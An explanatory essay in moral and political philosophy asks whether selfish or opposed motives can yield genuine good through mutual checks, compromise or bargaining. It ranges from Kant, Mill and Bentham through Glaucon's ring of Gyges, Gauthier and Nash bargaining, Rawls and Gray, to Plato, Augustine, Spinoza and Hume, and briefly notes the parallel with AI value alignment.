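# Can good come from a compromise between bad or opposed motives?

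## What exactly is being asked?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether selfish or malicious motives can produce something good when people set them against each other or combine them in a bargain. A motive here is the desire or concern that moves someone to act, as distinct from the act's results. Some writers hold that a well-designed arrangement can turn greed or ambition to everyone's advantage. Bernard Mandeville, notoriously, argued in the early eighteenth century that private vices make for public benefits. Others reply that such arrangements only limit the damage, and that an act done from a bad motive lacks the kind of value that matters most. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "compromise" and "good" to mean different things.

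### The two treasurers

Suppose a village hospital has a repair fund of £100,000, and two treasurers must both sign for any withdrawal. Both want to steal the money. Each suspects the other, so he reads the bank statements every week and refuses to sign anything odd, because any money the other man takes would be lost to him. For ten years the fund stays intact, and the patients think the hospital has two unusually careful treasurers. Then the two men talk frankly, and within a week they have both signed a withdrawal form and taken £50,000 each.

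A mutual check protected the fund for ten years: the treasurers' opposed motives restrained each other without any agreement. Neither man aimed at this result. Each would most like to steal the whole fund himself. His second choice would be an even split, his third would be to leave the fund where it is, since that keeps his chance of stealing it, and his last would be for the other man to steal it all. The hospital kept its money because the two men were stuck with their third choice. Anything that let them reach their second would end the protection, and a conversation was enough to do that. Auditors know this problem well, because a rule requiring two signatures stops a lone thief but fails when the signers collude.

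The conversation produced a compromise, a settlement in which each party accepts less than it wants to reach agreement. Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, gives three conditions: both sides make concessions, both do so voluntarily, and some of their disagreement remains. If the buyer and seller of an old apartment talk until they both believe in the same price, they have agreed but not compromised, because neither has anything left to concede. The treasurers meet the third condition as long as each still thinks he deserved the lot. Some philosophers don't count mere deals as compromises, but Räikkä does, and the treasurers' split is a compromise in that broad sense. The political philosopher Fabian Wendt adds that the parties to a compromise regard it as second-best, as both treasurers regarded the split, but that they can have moral reasons for agreeing to it as well as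 self-interested ones.

Aggregation is something else again. It is a rule that turns many people's preferences or judgments into one ranking or choice, and it requires nobody to watch anybody or to settle with anybody. Imagine that the treasurers hand their rankings to a clerk who applies such a rule. Both men put the split above the intact fund, so any rule that follows the two of them where they are unanimous will favour the split over leaving the money alone. Now add the rankings of four hundred patients who would like the hospital to have a roof, and let the majority decide between those two options. The fund stays put. The treasurers are as greedy as before, and the only difference is whose rankings went in. (The word "compromise" began nearer to the clerk than to the conversation. According to the reference entry *Compromise*, the Latin *compromissum* was a promise by two disputing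 parties to submit to the judgment of an arbiter.)

Many rules of this sort also assume that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in the chapter *Good and Action*, thought that if we can make such an overall judgment at all, we must make it from the standpoint of a community that includes everyone concerned. He left open whether it is logically legitimate to talk of a community's good.

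Designers of AI systems face this question mainly when they combine different people's preferences. Value alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue aims that fit human values, but the people whose values are meant to supply those aims disagree, and some of them want others to suffer. Whatever rule a designer uses to combine their preferences, someone can ask whether the result is good or only what those particular inputs happened to yield, just as the hospital could ask about the clerk's result.

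### What might be good about it

During the ten safe years, the outcome was plainly good for the hospital. The men's acts in those years, refusing to sign odd cheques, were what an honest treasurer would have done. The men themselves were thieves who had not yet had a chance to steal. The two-signature rule is an institution, so it has to be judged by how it works with all the people who might hold the posts. It works well with rival thieves and badly with thieves who are friends, and with honest treasurers it mostly adds paperwork.

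A person can therefore approve of the outcome and the rule while having a low opinion of the treasurers. Von Wright distinguished the good act, the good intention and the good man for similar reasons. He called an intention morally good if and only if the agent intends some good to somebody for its own sake and foresees no harm to anybody. In his example, a master looks after his servants well so that they will be fitter to work hard for him. The servants benefit, but the master has no morally good intention towards them. Likewise, the rival treasurer has no morally good intention when he refuses to sign. His intention is not morally bad either, unless thwarting a thief counts as harming the thief.

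Von Wright required much less for a morally bad intention. The agent only has to foresee harm to someone. A man who opens a window to hear the birds, knowing that another person in the room may well catch cold, has a morally bad intention even though he doesn't want anybody to be ill. By that standard the split is bad even if the treasurers are only greedy and bear the hospital no ill will.

It is also unclear what it means to ask whether the resulting good is *genuine*. Someone may mean that the result meets an independent standard, one that could be stated before the process began and without mentioning it. Selfish people can sometimes meet such a standard reliably. If two greedy children share a cake, and one cuts while the other chooses, each can get at least half by her own estimate, and greed makes the cutter careful. In other cases the standard is just as clear, but no procedure is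 sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but sometimes it does the opposite. The treasurers' rivalry is more like the trial than the cake, since it kept the money safe for a time and then failed.

Someone else may mean that the people who brought about the good must deserve credit for it. Philosophers use "moral worth" for the credit a person deserves for a right act, given why he did it. On the ordinary view, the treasurers deserve no such credit for the intact fund, just as a burglar who accidentally sets off an alarm deserves no thanks for alerting the police.

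Or the thought may be that agreement itself makes a result good, just as a fair lottery makes its result fair whoever wins. This reverses the verdict on the treasurers, since both of them agreed to the theft and nobody agreed to the ten years of safety. Surely the hospital should have had a say. But then agreement makes a result good only once someone has settled who has to agree and on what conditions, and the treasurers' own agreement cannot settle that. Räikkä holds that a voluntary compromise binds the parties much as a promise does. Yet if one treasurer had lost his nerve at the last minute and locked the form in a drawer, it is hard to believe that he would have owed his partner an apology.

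### Do motives bear on rightness?

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, including children. His customers get honest service. But where there is plenty of trade, self-interest requires this of a prudent merchant, so Kant saw no reason to credit him with principles of honesty or any particular fondness for his customers. The merchant's conduct conforms to duty but lacks moral worth, which for Kant lies in the maxim, the principle on which a person acts, and not in what the act achieves.

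To explain the example, J. David Velleman adds a second shopkeeper who would prefer to shortchange people and refrains only because morality forbids it. On Kant's view this man's act does have moral worth, and Velleman counts the special value Kant finds in such reluctant duty among the most puzzling claims in the book. Kant was just as strict about kindness. He thought that helping others because one enjoys seeing them happy, like helping out of love of honour, may deserve praise and encouragement but not esteem.

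None of this makes the merchant's fair price wrong, but Kant had another complaint about such acts, which concerns how long they last. He wrote that when something other than the moral law leads a person to conform to it, the conformity is "only contingent and precarious", because such a motive will now and then produce lawful acts but more often unlawful ones. He offered no evidence there for "more often", and a busy market may well be a counterexample. "Precarious" is harder to dismiss, because the merchant's honesty depends on there being a lot of trade, just as the treasurers' honesty depended on their not being on speaking terms. In a village with one shop, the merchant's motive could just as easily lead to a higher price.

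John Stuart Mill separated the act from the agent more sharply. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. Mill held that the motive matters a great deal in judging the man's worth but does not affect the morality of the act. He thought people do 99 percent of things from motives other than duty, and rightly so if the acts don't violate duty.

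J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with another rescue. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Davies asked whether this rescue was morally right. Mill answered in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the morality of the act depends entirely on it. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. On his view, the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in intention as well as motive, because pulling the man out is the first step of an act far more atrocious than leaving the man to drown.

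This reply makes the treasurers a harder case than the paid rescuer. A treasurer who guards the fund so that he can empty it later looks rather like the tyrant, because he guards it as an early step in a theft. Another treasurer might leave the same bank statements but have no such plan, and guard the fund only because he cannot bear to see his rival rich. He is like the rescuer who hopes for a reward, and on Mill's account he acts rightly.

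Mill singled out Jeremy Bentham as the writer who had taken the most trouble over motive and intention. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham also defended a stronger claim, that no motive is bad in itself. He argued that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, and that a motive is only pleasure or pain operating in a certain manner, since people always act to get some pleasure or avoid some pain. So motives are good or bad only by their effects, and any kind of motive can lead to good, bad or indifferent acts.

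Bentham blamed ordinary vocabulary for hiding the fact that the same motive can lead to good or bad acts. In his *Introduction*, one man kills another's enemy for money, and a second ploughs another's field for money. People call the first motive "lucre" and the second "industry", but both are pecuniary interest. Similarly, resentment leads a robber to hang the person who prosecuted him and a son to prosecute his father's murderer, but people call the son's resentment laudable or talk about filial piety instead.

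Bentham accepted what this implies about malice. He called the pleasure that a cruel man takes in his adversary's pain a "wretched pleasure", but held that, apart from its consequences, it is as good as any other pleasure that is no more intense. Many people will see this as a reason to reject his premise that all pleasure is good in itself. They can still accept the more modest observation that the same motive lies behind the ploughing and the killing. The premise matters most to anyone who adds up satisfactions, because they would have to count a sadist's along with everybody else's.

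Kant, Bentham and Mill disagree less about the treasurers' ten safe years than one might expect. Kant's shopkeeper passage concerns credit, and by its reasoning the treasurers deserve none. Bentham judged by effects, a separate standard by which keeping greed in check for ten years did the hospital good. Mill addresses both questions by judging the act and the man separately, though his judgment of the act is subject to the trouble about intention. Mill and Kant disagree mainly about why the man's motive should matter. For Mill it matters especially as a sign of character, a disposition likely to lead to useful or harmful acts. Kant held that usefulness neither adds to the worth of a good will nor takes away from it. Neither the shopkeeper's story nor the rescuer's bears on whether agreement could make a result good, since nobody in either story makes an agreement.

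### Bad motives and opposed motives

Two motives are opposed when satisfying one frustrates the other, and they can be opposed without either being bad. Räikkä describes two friends, Cecilia and Deborah, who can only meet on Sunday mornings. Cecilia thinks she should go to church then, and Deborah wants to visit her sick mother. Neither has to think the other is mistaken. They can take turns keeping each other company, or each can skip her usual Sunday plans once a month. Both lose something, but it would be odd to call either motive bad.

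The result is reversed if people like these run the hospital's fund. One treasurer wants to mend the roof, the other wants an ambulance, and neither will sign for the other's project. The money is safe, but the roof leaks for ten years. Here the mutual check causes the harm, and a compromise would end it, with half the roof mended this year and a second-hand ambulance bought next year. The thieves' rivalry was useful, and their settlement harmful, because of their motives.

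Decent motives do not guarantee a decent compromise, however. In another of Räikkä's cases, two doctors want to save a patient with heart problems. One favours treatment A and the other treatment B, and both know that the treatments in between are much riskier than either. It would be best for one of them to give way. If neither does, a compromise is worse for the patient than either doctor's plan, but better than continued argument, in which case he will probably die soon. So whether a compromise looks good or bad depends on what one compares it with. The alternative also differs greatly from case to case, from the patient's probable death if the doctors fail to agree to the hospital keeping its money if the thieves do.

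## Is justice itself a compromise between selfish motives?

How good a compromise looks depends on what it is compared with, and an old theory of justice relies on such a comparison. In *Republic*, Plato has his brother Glaucon present the theory to Socrates. Glaucon doesn't believe it, but he hears it everywhere and has never heard it refuted to his satisfaction, so he wants Socrates to refute it.

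Glaucon first asks what kind of good justice is. People want harmless pleasures for their own sake, and health both for its own sake and for its results. They put up with medical treatment, or with earning a living, only for the results. Socrates thinks justice is like health. Glaucon replies that most people think it is like medical treatment, and that they support this view with a story about its origin.

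According to the story, doing wrong is by nature good for the person who does it and suffering wrong is bad, but the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. Once people have experienced both, those who can't do wrong without suffering it decide that they are better off agreeing neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. They make laws and covenants, and they call whatever these command "just". Justice therefore lies between the best position, which is to do wrong with impunity, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong and be unable to take revenge. People accept it only because they are too weak to get the best. A real man who had the power to do wrong would be mad to make such an agreement.

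An example with invented numbers shows why the story needs each of these claims. Suppose that when one neighbour robs another, the robber gains 2 and the victim loses 5. Two neighbours who rob each other each end up at −3, and agreeing to stop brings them back to 0. If the robber gained 5 and the victim lost only 2, they would each end up 3 ahead by robbing each other and would have no reason to agree to stop. With the original numbers, a man strong enough to rob without being robbed gains 2, which he would lose under the agreement.

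On this account, justice benefits everyone in the agreement, but only by preventing harm. Anyone who could get the same protection without keeping his side of the deal would have no reason to keep it.

### The ring of Gyges

Glaucon tests this with another story. A shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges, climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He finds that turning the ring's setting towards himself makes him invisible. He arranges to be one of the messengers to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one given to a just man and one to an unjust man. He predicts that both would steal from the market, walk into other people's houses and kill anyone they liked. People would think anyone who refused to use his ring a great fool, but they would praise him to each other's faces for fear of suffering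 wrong themselves.

The ring takes away a man's weakness and changes nothing else about him. If only weakness kept him just, his conduct should change at once. The conversation between the two hospital treasurers had much the same effect, since it freed each from the one man watching him. But Glaucon has no evidence that everybody would behave like the shepherd. He relies on his listeners to expect it of other people, and perhaps of themselves. And even if everybody would use the ring, they might all be making a mistake.

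Glaucon therefore adds a comparison of two whole lives. One man is perfectly unjust and has a perfect reputation for justice, with the offices, marriages and profits that go with it. The other is perfectly just, but everyone thinks him a villain, and he is tortured on the rack and then crucified. If justice is good in itself, the second man should be happier, and Glaucon wants to hear why.

Socrates gives the core of his answer in Book IV, where he divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, the part that feels anger and pride. A person is just when each part does its own work and reason rules with spirit as its ally. In an unjust person the parts are in conflict. Justice is to the soul what health is to the body, so doing wrong harms the wrongdoer, and the story about the origin of justice is mistaken to start from the claim that doing wrong is good for the person who does it. Anyone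 who understood this would have no use for the ring. In Book X Socrates says outright that the soul should do what is just whether or not it has the ring.

In 1963 the philosopher David Sachs pointed out a gap in this reply. Glaucon had asked about justice in the ordinary sense, which means not stealing, not cheating and so on. Socrates answers with an account of inner order, but he still has to show that a man with an orderly soul won't steal. In Book IV he asks whether anyone would expect such a man to embezzle a deposit of gold. Glaucon agrees that nobody would, and they move on. Later Socrates adds that someone whose desires run strongly towards learning has less appetite left for money. This may well be true of some scholars, but Glaucon was worried about a disciplined, clear-headed thief, and such a man doesn't seem impossible.

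### A bargain between rich and poor

Modern defenders of accounts like Glaucon's mostly set aside questions about the soul and ask whether a bargain could explain the morality people actually have. Gilbert Harman, in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish translation of his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", argued that morality arises when the members of a group reach an implicit agreement. People agree, in his sense, when each intends to act in a certain way on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. They reach this agreement by adjusting to one another over time, each considering his own interests.

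Harman supported this with a puzzle about harming and helping. A doctor has five patients who will die without transplants and a sixth whose organs are healthy. Most people think he must not cut up the sixth to save the five, although they also think he should help as many patients as he can. This would be odd if morality came from sympathy, because five deaths should draw more sympathy than one. Harman thought a bargain would explain it. Rich and poor, strong and weak all gain from a rule against harming one another. But a rule that everyone must do all they can for people in need would mainly benefit the poor and the weak, and the rich and the strong would resist it because they would do most of the helping. The likely compromise is a strong rule against harm and a weaker rule about help, which is roughly what people believe.

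He offered this as a hypothesis to explain the belief and stressed that he was not endorsing it. But unequal power may not be needed to explain it. Two equally rich neighbours might settle on the same pair of rules, because leaving someone alone usually takes little sacrifice and helping him can take a great deal. And if unequal power does shape the rules, it should weaken the rule against harm as well as the rule about help, because Glaucon's strong man has little to fear from the weak.

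Agreements made under duress pose another problem. Most people think they aren't binding, and this looks like a moral principle that comes before any agreement. Harman replied that the principle concerns agreement as a ritual, such as signing a form, and is itself part of what people have agreed to in the deeper sense of sharing intentions. He allowed that a society might consider it wrong to force terms on people in a weak position, yet have forced its basic terms on some of its own members. Its morality would then be incoherent, and its members could criticise that morality without appealing to any outside standard.

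Harman illustrated the limits of such criticism with two slave-owning societies. In the first, other parts of the shared morality imply that nobody should own slaves, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. An outsider can tell these owners that they ought to free their slaves. In the second, nothing in the shared morality counts against slavery. Harman thought such a society unlikely, but if it existed, an outsider could call it unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there. The outsider could not properly say that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves, because that would imply that they had a reason not to.

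The same goes for a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to despise everyone outside the "family" and whose job today is to kill a bank manager. On Harman's view, we can call him a criminal and an enemy, but we misuse language if we say that he ought not to kill the manager. The man with the ring is in much the same position if he never shared his neighbours' intentions. Glaucon wanted to know what reason such a man has to be just, and Harman's answer is that he may have none.

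### Rational bargainers

David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, set out to show that people who care only about their own interests have reason to accept impartial limits on how they pursue them. His starting point is that when everyone pursues their own interest directly, they often all do worse than they could.

Two collectors agree to swap stamps by post. If both send the stamps, each ends up with 3. If both send an empty envelope, each ends up with 1. If only one cheats, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each collector does better by sending an empty envelope, whatever the other does, so if both reason this way, they get 1 each instead of 3.

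Gauthier called a person who reasons like this a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser sends the stamps if he expects the other person to be a constrained maximiser too. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the argument for becoming a constrained maximiser. It is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get from people who share it, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it.

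All this depends on people being able to recognise one another's dispositions. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. By his way of calculating, with the payoffs above, if half of all collectors are constrained maximisers, they do better than the cheats only if they are more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. If only one collector in ten is a constrained maximiser, they must be more than six times as likely. So an honest collector may do worse than the cheats when most collectors cheat.

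A ring that hid a man's character as well as his body would defeat the argument, because he could cheat people and still have their trust. Even without a ring, many philosophers doubt the step from "it pays to have this disposition" to "it is rational to act on it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Jean Hampton posed a similar dilemma for Thomas Hobbes, who also derived social order from a contract between self-interested people. Whether greed and fear or calculation prevents people from cooperating before the contract, the same obstacle will remain after it. Constrained maximisation is meant to escape this by changing how people reason, but the philosopher Michael Moehler objects that this builds morality into practical reason, which was supposed to be the non-moral starting point.

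Nicholas Southwood also objects that someone who breaks a rule of this kind has reason to be annoyed with himself for miscalculating, but no reason to feel guilty about the person he has cheated. A possible reply comes from Gauthier's last chapter, which describes a "liberal individual" whose moral psychology has been shaped by living under mutually beneficial rules. If people do develop this way, selfish motives can set up an arrangement under which better ones grow. That people develop this way is a claim about human psychology, though, and doesn't follow from the bargain.

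Constrained maximisers also need terms to keep. Each party could begin by claiming the most that it could get while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. Its relative concession is then the fraction

(claim − what it gets) / (claim − what it would have without a deal).

The rule of minimax relative concession selects the terms that minimize the largest fraction of their possible gain that anyone gives up. If two people have 10 units to divide and would otherwise have nothing, each can claim all 10. If they get 5 each, both concede half. If they split it 6 and 4, the person who gets 4 concedes six-tenths, and she can point out that nobody had to concede that much.

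The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that in 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea of a bargain between maximisers. He instead described the parties as cooperators who don't want to leave any joint benefit unused, and who make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. But a party's proportionate gain is one minus its relative concession, so the new rule gives the same division as the old one from the same starting point.

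### What a threat is worth

John Nash had proposed a different rule in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If A would get *a* and B would get *b*, they should choose the shares *x* and *y* that make the product

(*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

as large as possible. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The parties leave no joint gain unused, and parties in identical positions get the same. It makes no difference if someone measures a party's utility on another scale, or if options that the parties would not have chosen anyway disappear.

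Now let A and B divide 10 units of transferable utility, which means that whatever one gives up the other gains in full. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so A and B must gain equally over the disagreement point. This gives

*x* = (10 + *a* − *b*)/2 and *y* = (10 − *a* + *b*)/2.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), each gets 5.

Now suppose A can credibly make failure worth −1 to itself and −6 to B, for instance by threatening to burn down B's barn, which would take A some petrol and trouble. Then A gets (10 − 1 + 6)/2 = 7.5 and B gets 2.5. A doesn't carry out the threat, but gains 2.5 units by being able to make failure worse for B. This larger share is A's threat advantage. A's gain is half the difference between the two losses, so even a threat that would make failure worth −5 to A and −6 to B moves half a unit to A.

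A's threat must be credible, but once the talks have failed, a merely selfish A would rather leave the barn alone and save itself the 1. For B to believe the threat, A must have committed itself beforehand, have a reputation to protect, or enjoy burning barns. If A enjoys it so much that the fire would be worth +1 to it, B has no reason to doubt the threat, and the shares become 8.5 and 1.5. Malice can therefore bring A a better deal than greed, even if A never burns the barn.

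These theories usually exclude envy and spite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher John Rawls and Gauthier both argued that they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible and are therefore irrational. "Impossible" seems too strong, since B would still sign for 1.5. These feelings are also common, so a theory that excludes them doesn't cover many people.

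Minimax relative concession doesn't help B either. If failing to agree would leave A with −1 and B with −6, A can claim 16, because B would pay up to 6 to save the barn, and B can claim 11. When A gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5, each concedes half of the 17 units between its claim and its disagreement point. The two rules always agree when two parties divide transferable utility, and any unfairness in the result comes from the disagreement point.

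The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite ran into the same problem in a 1954 lecture about two musicians who can hear each other through a wall. Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers the reverse. If they fail to agree, Matthew can keep playing. Braithwaite's method gave Matthew about three evenings for every two of Luke's, and he presented this as a fair division. Rawls objected that threat advantage is not a basis for fairness. Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less, and it is hard to see why that should entitle him to them. The same objection applies to dividing the resources of the distant future.

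Rawls's own remedy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was to have the parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are or what they own. Someone who doesn't know whether he is A or B cannot exploit A's advantage. But Rawls imposed this ignorance because he thought fairness required it, so he didn't claim to derive morality from selfishness alone.

### Where does the bargaining start?

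Gauthier lets the parties know who they are, so he needs another way to deal with the barn. He rejects two starting points that economists had proposed. James Buchanan began from whatever happens when people don't cooperate. If A would steal 2 units from B, the starting point is (2, −2), and Nash's formula gives A 7 and B 3. John Harsanyi began from the threats, which gives A 7.5 and B 2.5. Gauthier instead rules out every advantage that a party gains by making another worse off. He calls this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land for themselves leave "enough, and as good" for others.

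*Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that the proviso forbids people to worsen the situation of others unless they have to do so to avoid worsening their own. A has worsened B's situation if B would have fared better in A's absence. Without A, B would still have the barn and the 2 units, so neither the theft nor the threat can count. Bargaining therefore starts from (0, 0), and each party gets 5.

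Gauthier argues that a selfish A should agree to start there because A wants B to keep the agreement as well as make it. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes a passage in which he imagines someone seizing the products of his labour and then offering him a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." If B feels the same way, A will have to spend some of its extra 2.5 units on guards.

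This is a real disadvantage, but it may not be enough. A share of 2.5 is far better than −6, and as long as A can still burn the barn, a selfish B has good reason to keep its word. B could announce beforehand that it will never accept terms that rest on a threat. But A could announce just as firmly that it will accept nothing less than 7.5, and rational self-interest alone doesn't determine which of them must back down.

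Some critics conclude that the proviso is a moral standard from outside the bargain. According to the essay *Providing for Rights*, Gauthier relies on natural rights theory, because his bargainers start from where they would be if they had never violated each other's rights. Lehning likewise finds that rights are the basis of the agreement, not something the parties agree on. This is awkward for the theory because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains, theories of this kind are supposed to justify a rule by the fact that everyone would agree to it. If the parties need a moral rule before they can begin, their agreement cannot justify that rule.

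The proviso also distinguishes between worsening someone's situation and failing to better it. A may not threaten to burn B's barn. But if the barn catches fire by itself and A owns the only hose in the village, A may demand nearly everything B has before turning on the tap, because without A the barn would have burned down anyway. Harman explained this distinction between harming and not helping as the result of a bargain, but Gauthier needs it before bargaining begins, so they cannot both be right about where it comes from.

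None of this makes the proviso a bad standard, and most people would probably think a split of 5 each fairer than one of 7.5 and 2.5. But the division is fair because of the proviso. The parties' selfishness explains only why they want to divide the 10 units at all.

The proviso does much less for people with nothing to bargain with. Suppose C can neither add to the 10 units nor threaten to reduce them. A and B then have no selfish reason to offer C anything, or even to include C in the bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those whom such theories may leave out. Forbidding past and present plunder doesn't bring them into the bargain, and it doesn't remove the advantage that greater natural talent gives some of the bargainers. Being left out can also be worse than getting nothing, as it was for the hospital when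 its treasurers made their deal.

Several philosophers have tried to find a place for C. Lawrence Becker proposed a social insurance scheme that would guarantee a dignified standard of care, and he thought it would benefit everyone. But people who know they are healthy will want to pay lower premiums than the others. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argued that people who depend on care contribute by building trust, which makes agreements easier to enforce for everybody. For animals, Andrew Cohen's approach allows Bob to refuse to deal with Jane unless she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. This protects Rosko as long as Bob is fond of him and has something Jane wants, but it doesn't protect a stray.

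### Truces and shared principles

Even if everyone takes part in the negotiation and the terms are fair, the settlement may last only as long as the balance of power behind it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls used the term modus vivendi for a settlement that the parties keep only while it serves their interests. His example was a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Neither gains by breaking it as things stand, but both are ready to pursue their aims at the other's expense if things change. He thought sixteenth-century toleration between Catholics and Protestants was a modus vivendi. Both sides believed a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either, once strong enough, would have abandoned toleration.

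Rawls contrasted this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might defend freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he values independence of mind. If Catholics come to outnumber atheists by ten to one, her reason is as good as before. Rawls's test is whether a party still keeps to the terms once it is strong enough to do as it likes, which is rather like the ring of Gyges on the scale of a country.

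He also thought that a modus vivendi could develop into something better. People may first accept a constitution as a truce, then find that it works, and gradually come to value its principles for their own sake. The original motives would then help explain how a good arrangement began, but other motives would sustain it.

The English philosopher John Gray thinks that modus vivendi is worth having without any such development. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that human beings can flourish in many incompatible ways of life and that no common scale ranks them all. People who live differently disagree about justice as well as religion, so he saw no prospect that they would all accept Rawls's principles. They can still share an interest in peace and build institutions that let them live side by side. They needn't be selfish to want this, since people with strong moral convictions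 also have to find a way to live with neighbours who have different ones.

Gray doesn't approve of every truce. He held that some evils, such as genocide and torture, prevent people from living any kind of worthwhile life, and that a legitimate government must not inflict them. Like the proviso, this standard doesn't come from bargaining between the parties. Gray requires less agreement than Rawls does, so hostile groups can meet his terms more easily, but the weaker group has little assurance about what will happen when the stronger one no longer needs peace. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes granted French Protestants toleration, and the accompanying terms let them keep fortified towns to defend it. They lost the towns' protection in 1629, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Rawls's account would lead one to expect the revocation, though it came fifty-six years after the Protestants lost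 that protection.

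## Can a person become good by setting one bad motive against another?

A truce between hostile groups lasts only while neither is strong enough to break it, and one person's motives can hold each other in check in a similar way. Suppose a soldier is afraid of dying, but stays at his post because he is even more afraid that his friends will call him a coward if he runs away. This is a mutual check rather than a compromise, because there has been no agreement. The people behind him are safer because he stays, and they will probably call him brave.

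In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that a person cannot become good this way. On the day of his execution, he explains to his friends why a philosopher does not fear death. Other people consider death a great evil, he says, so they face it only from fear of something worse. They are brave because they are afraid, which he thinks is absurd. He sees the same problem in people who eat and drink sensibly. They resist some pleasures only because they are ruled by others and afraid of missing them.

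Plato has Socrates compare setting one bad motive against another to changing coins. People exchange pleasures for pleasures and fears for fears, when the only coin worth having is wisdom. He calls virtue that consists of such exchanges a "painted imitation", with nothing healthy or true in it. A man who skips wine tonight so that he can enjoy a wedding tomorrow has made a sensible trade, but he still values only pleasure.

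The soldier still stays at his post. The paper *Deficient virtue in the Phaedo* stresses that people like him do perform brave and temperate acts, but it finds two faults in these people. They act for the sake of bodily pleasure and pain, which in the dialogue include fear, honour and shame, rather than for the sake of wisdom or virtue. They also do the right thing only when the calculation favours it, so they will stop when it doesn't. The paper treats Glaucon's account of justice as another case, in which people are just out of greed, as the soldier is brave out of fear.

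Later in the dialogue Socrates is kinder. He says that people who have practised "popular and social" virtue by habit, without philosophy, are the happiest non-philosophers. After death they will probably come back as bees, wasps or ants, or as decent human beings again. *Deficient virtue in the Phaedo* argues that both passages describe the same condition, though some scholars think the later one describes a better one. If the condition is the same, Plato thought that careful trading in pleasures and fears could make someone a good neighbour, and even a fairly happy one, without giving him real virtue.

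### The Romans and their love of glory

Augustine made a similar judgment about the Romans as a people in *City of God*, written in the early fifth century. He wanted to explain why God had let them rule so much of the world although they worshipped false gods, and he found part of the answer in the historian Sallust. The early Romans loved glory so strongly that they suppressed every other desire for it. They were free with their money, content with moderate fortunes, and ready to put their country's safety before their own. But Augustine agreed with the poet Horace that the love of praise is itself a vice. He wrote that those who use it to restrain lower desires are "not indeed yet holy, but only less base".

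Augustine explained part of what makes love of glory "less base." People who want glory try not to displease those who judge well, so they have some reason to behave decently. A man who wants power and doesn't care what others think of him lacks even that reason, and Augustine's example was Nero. But love of glory can also lead to harm. Sallust had praised Julius Caesar for wanting a new war in which his talents could shine. Augustine remarked that heroes of this sort were always praying for the goddess of war to stir up wretched nations so they could show their courage. If Caesar had cared less for glory, he might have killed fewer Gauls, though he might also have stolen more from the treasury.

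Fear also made the Romans behave better for a while. According to Sallust, whose account Augustine repeats, the patricians governed fairly after they expelled the kings, but only while they feared the exiled King Tarquin and were at war with his allies. Once the danger passed, they flogged the common people and drove them off their land. The conflict between the two classes lasted until the second war with Carthage frightened both into making peace. This fits the complaint that good conduct motivated by fear ends when the fear does, although Sallust was a moralist and may have arranged the history to suit the lesson.

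Augustine advised his readers to resist the love of praise or, if they couldn't get rid of it, to love righteousness more. This is curious advice from a critic of the Romans, because it also uses a stronger love to restrain a weaker one.

### Is all self-control like this?

In his *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued that only a contrary and stronger emotion can control or destroy an emotion, so setting one motive against another is the only possible kind of self-control. The truth of what we know about good and bad can't control an emotion by itself, just as the sun still looks about two hundred feet away after we learn its real distance. False news can remove a fear as well as true news can. A frightened soldier who is told that the enemy has gone home will calm down whether or not they have. Knowledge of good and evil therefore restrains a passion only in so far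 as it is itself an emotion, and Spinoza thought that stronger passions often overcome it.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by a different argument. He held that a passion cannot contradict truth or reason because, unlike a belief, it isn't a copy of something that it could copy wrongly. Only another passion can oppose it. When two contrary passions meet, Hume wrote, the weaker cancels as much of the stronger as it can, and only the remainder affects the mind.

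Hume thought that few people love any one person more than themselves, but that nearly everyone's kind affections, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. Most of this kindness goes to family and friends, though, so it gives a father more reason to take a stranger's goods. Goodwill towards people in general would discourage this but is too weak to prevent it. Hume concluded that only self-interest can control self-interest, by changing direction. A little reflection is enough for people to see that they will get more by living in a society where everyone leaves other people's possessions alone. He added that self-interest has this effect whether we call it a virtue or a vice.

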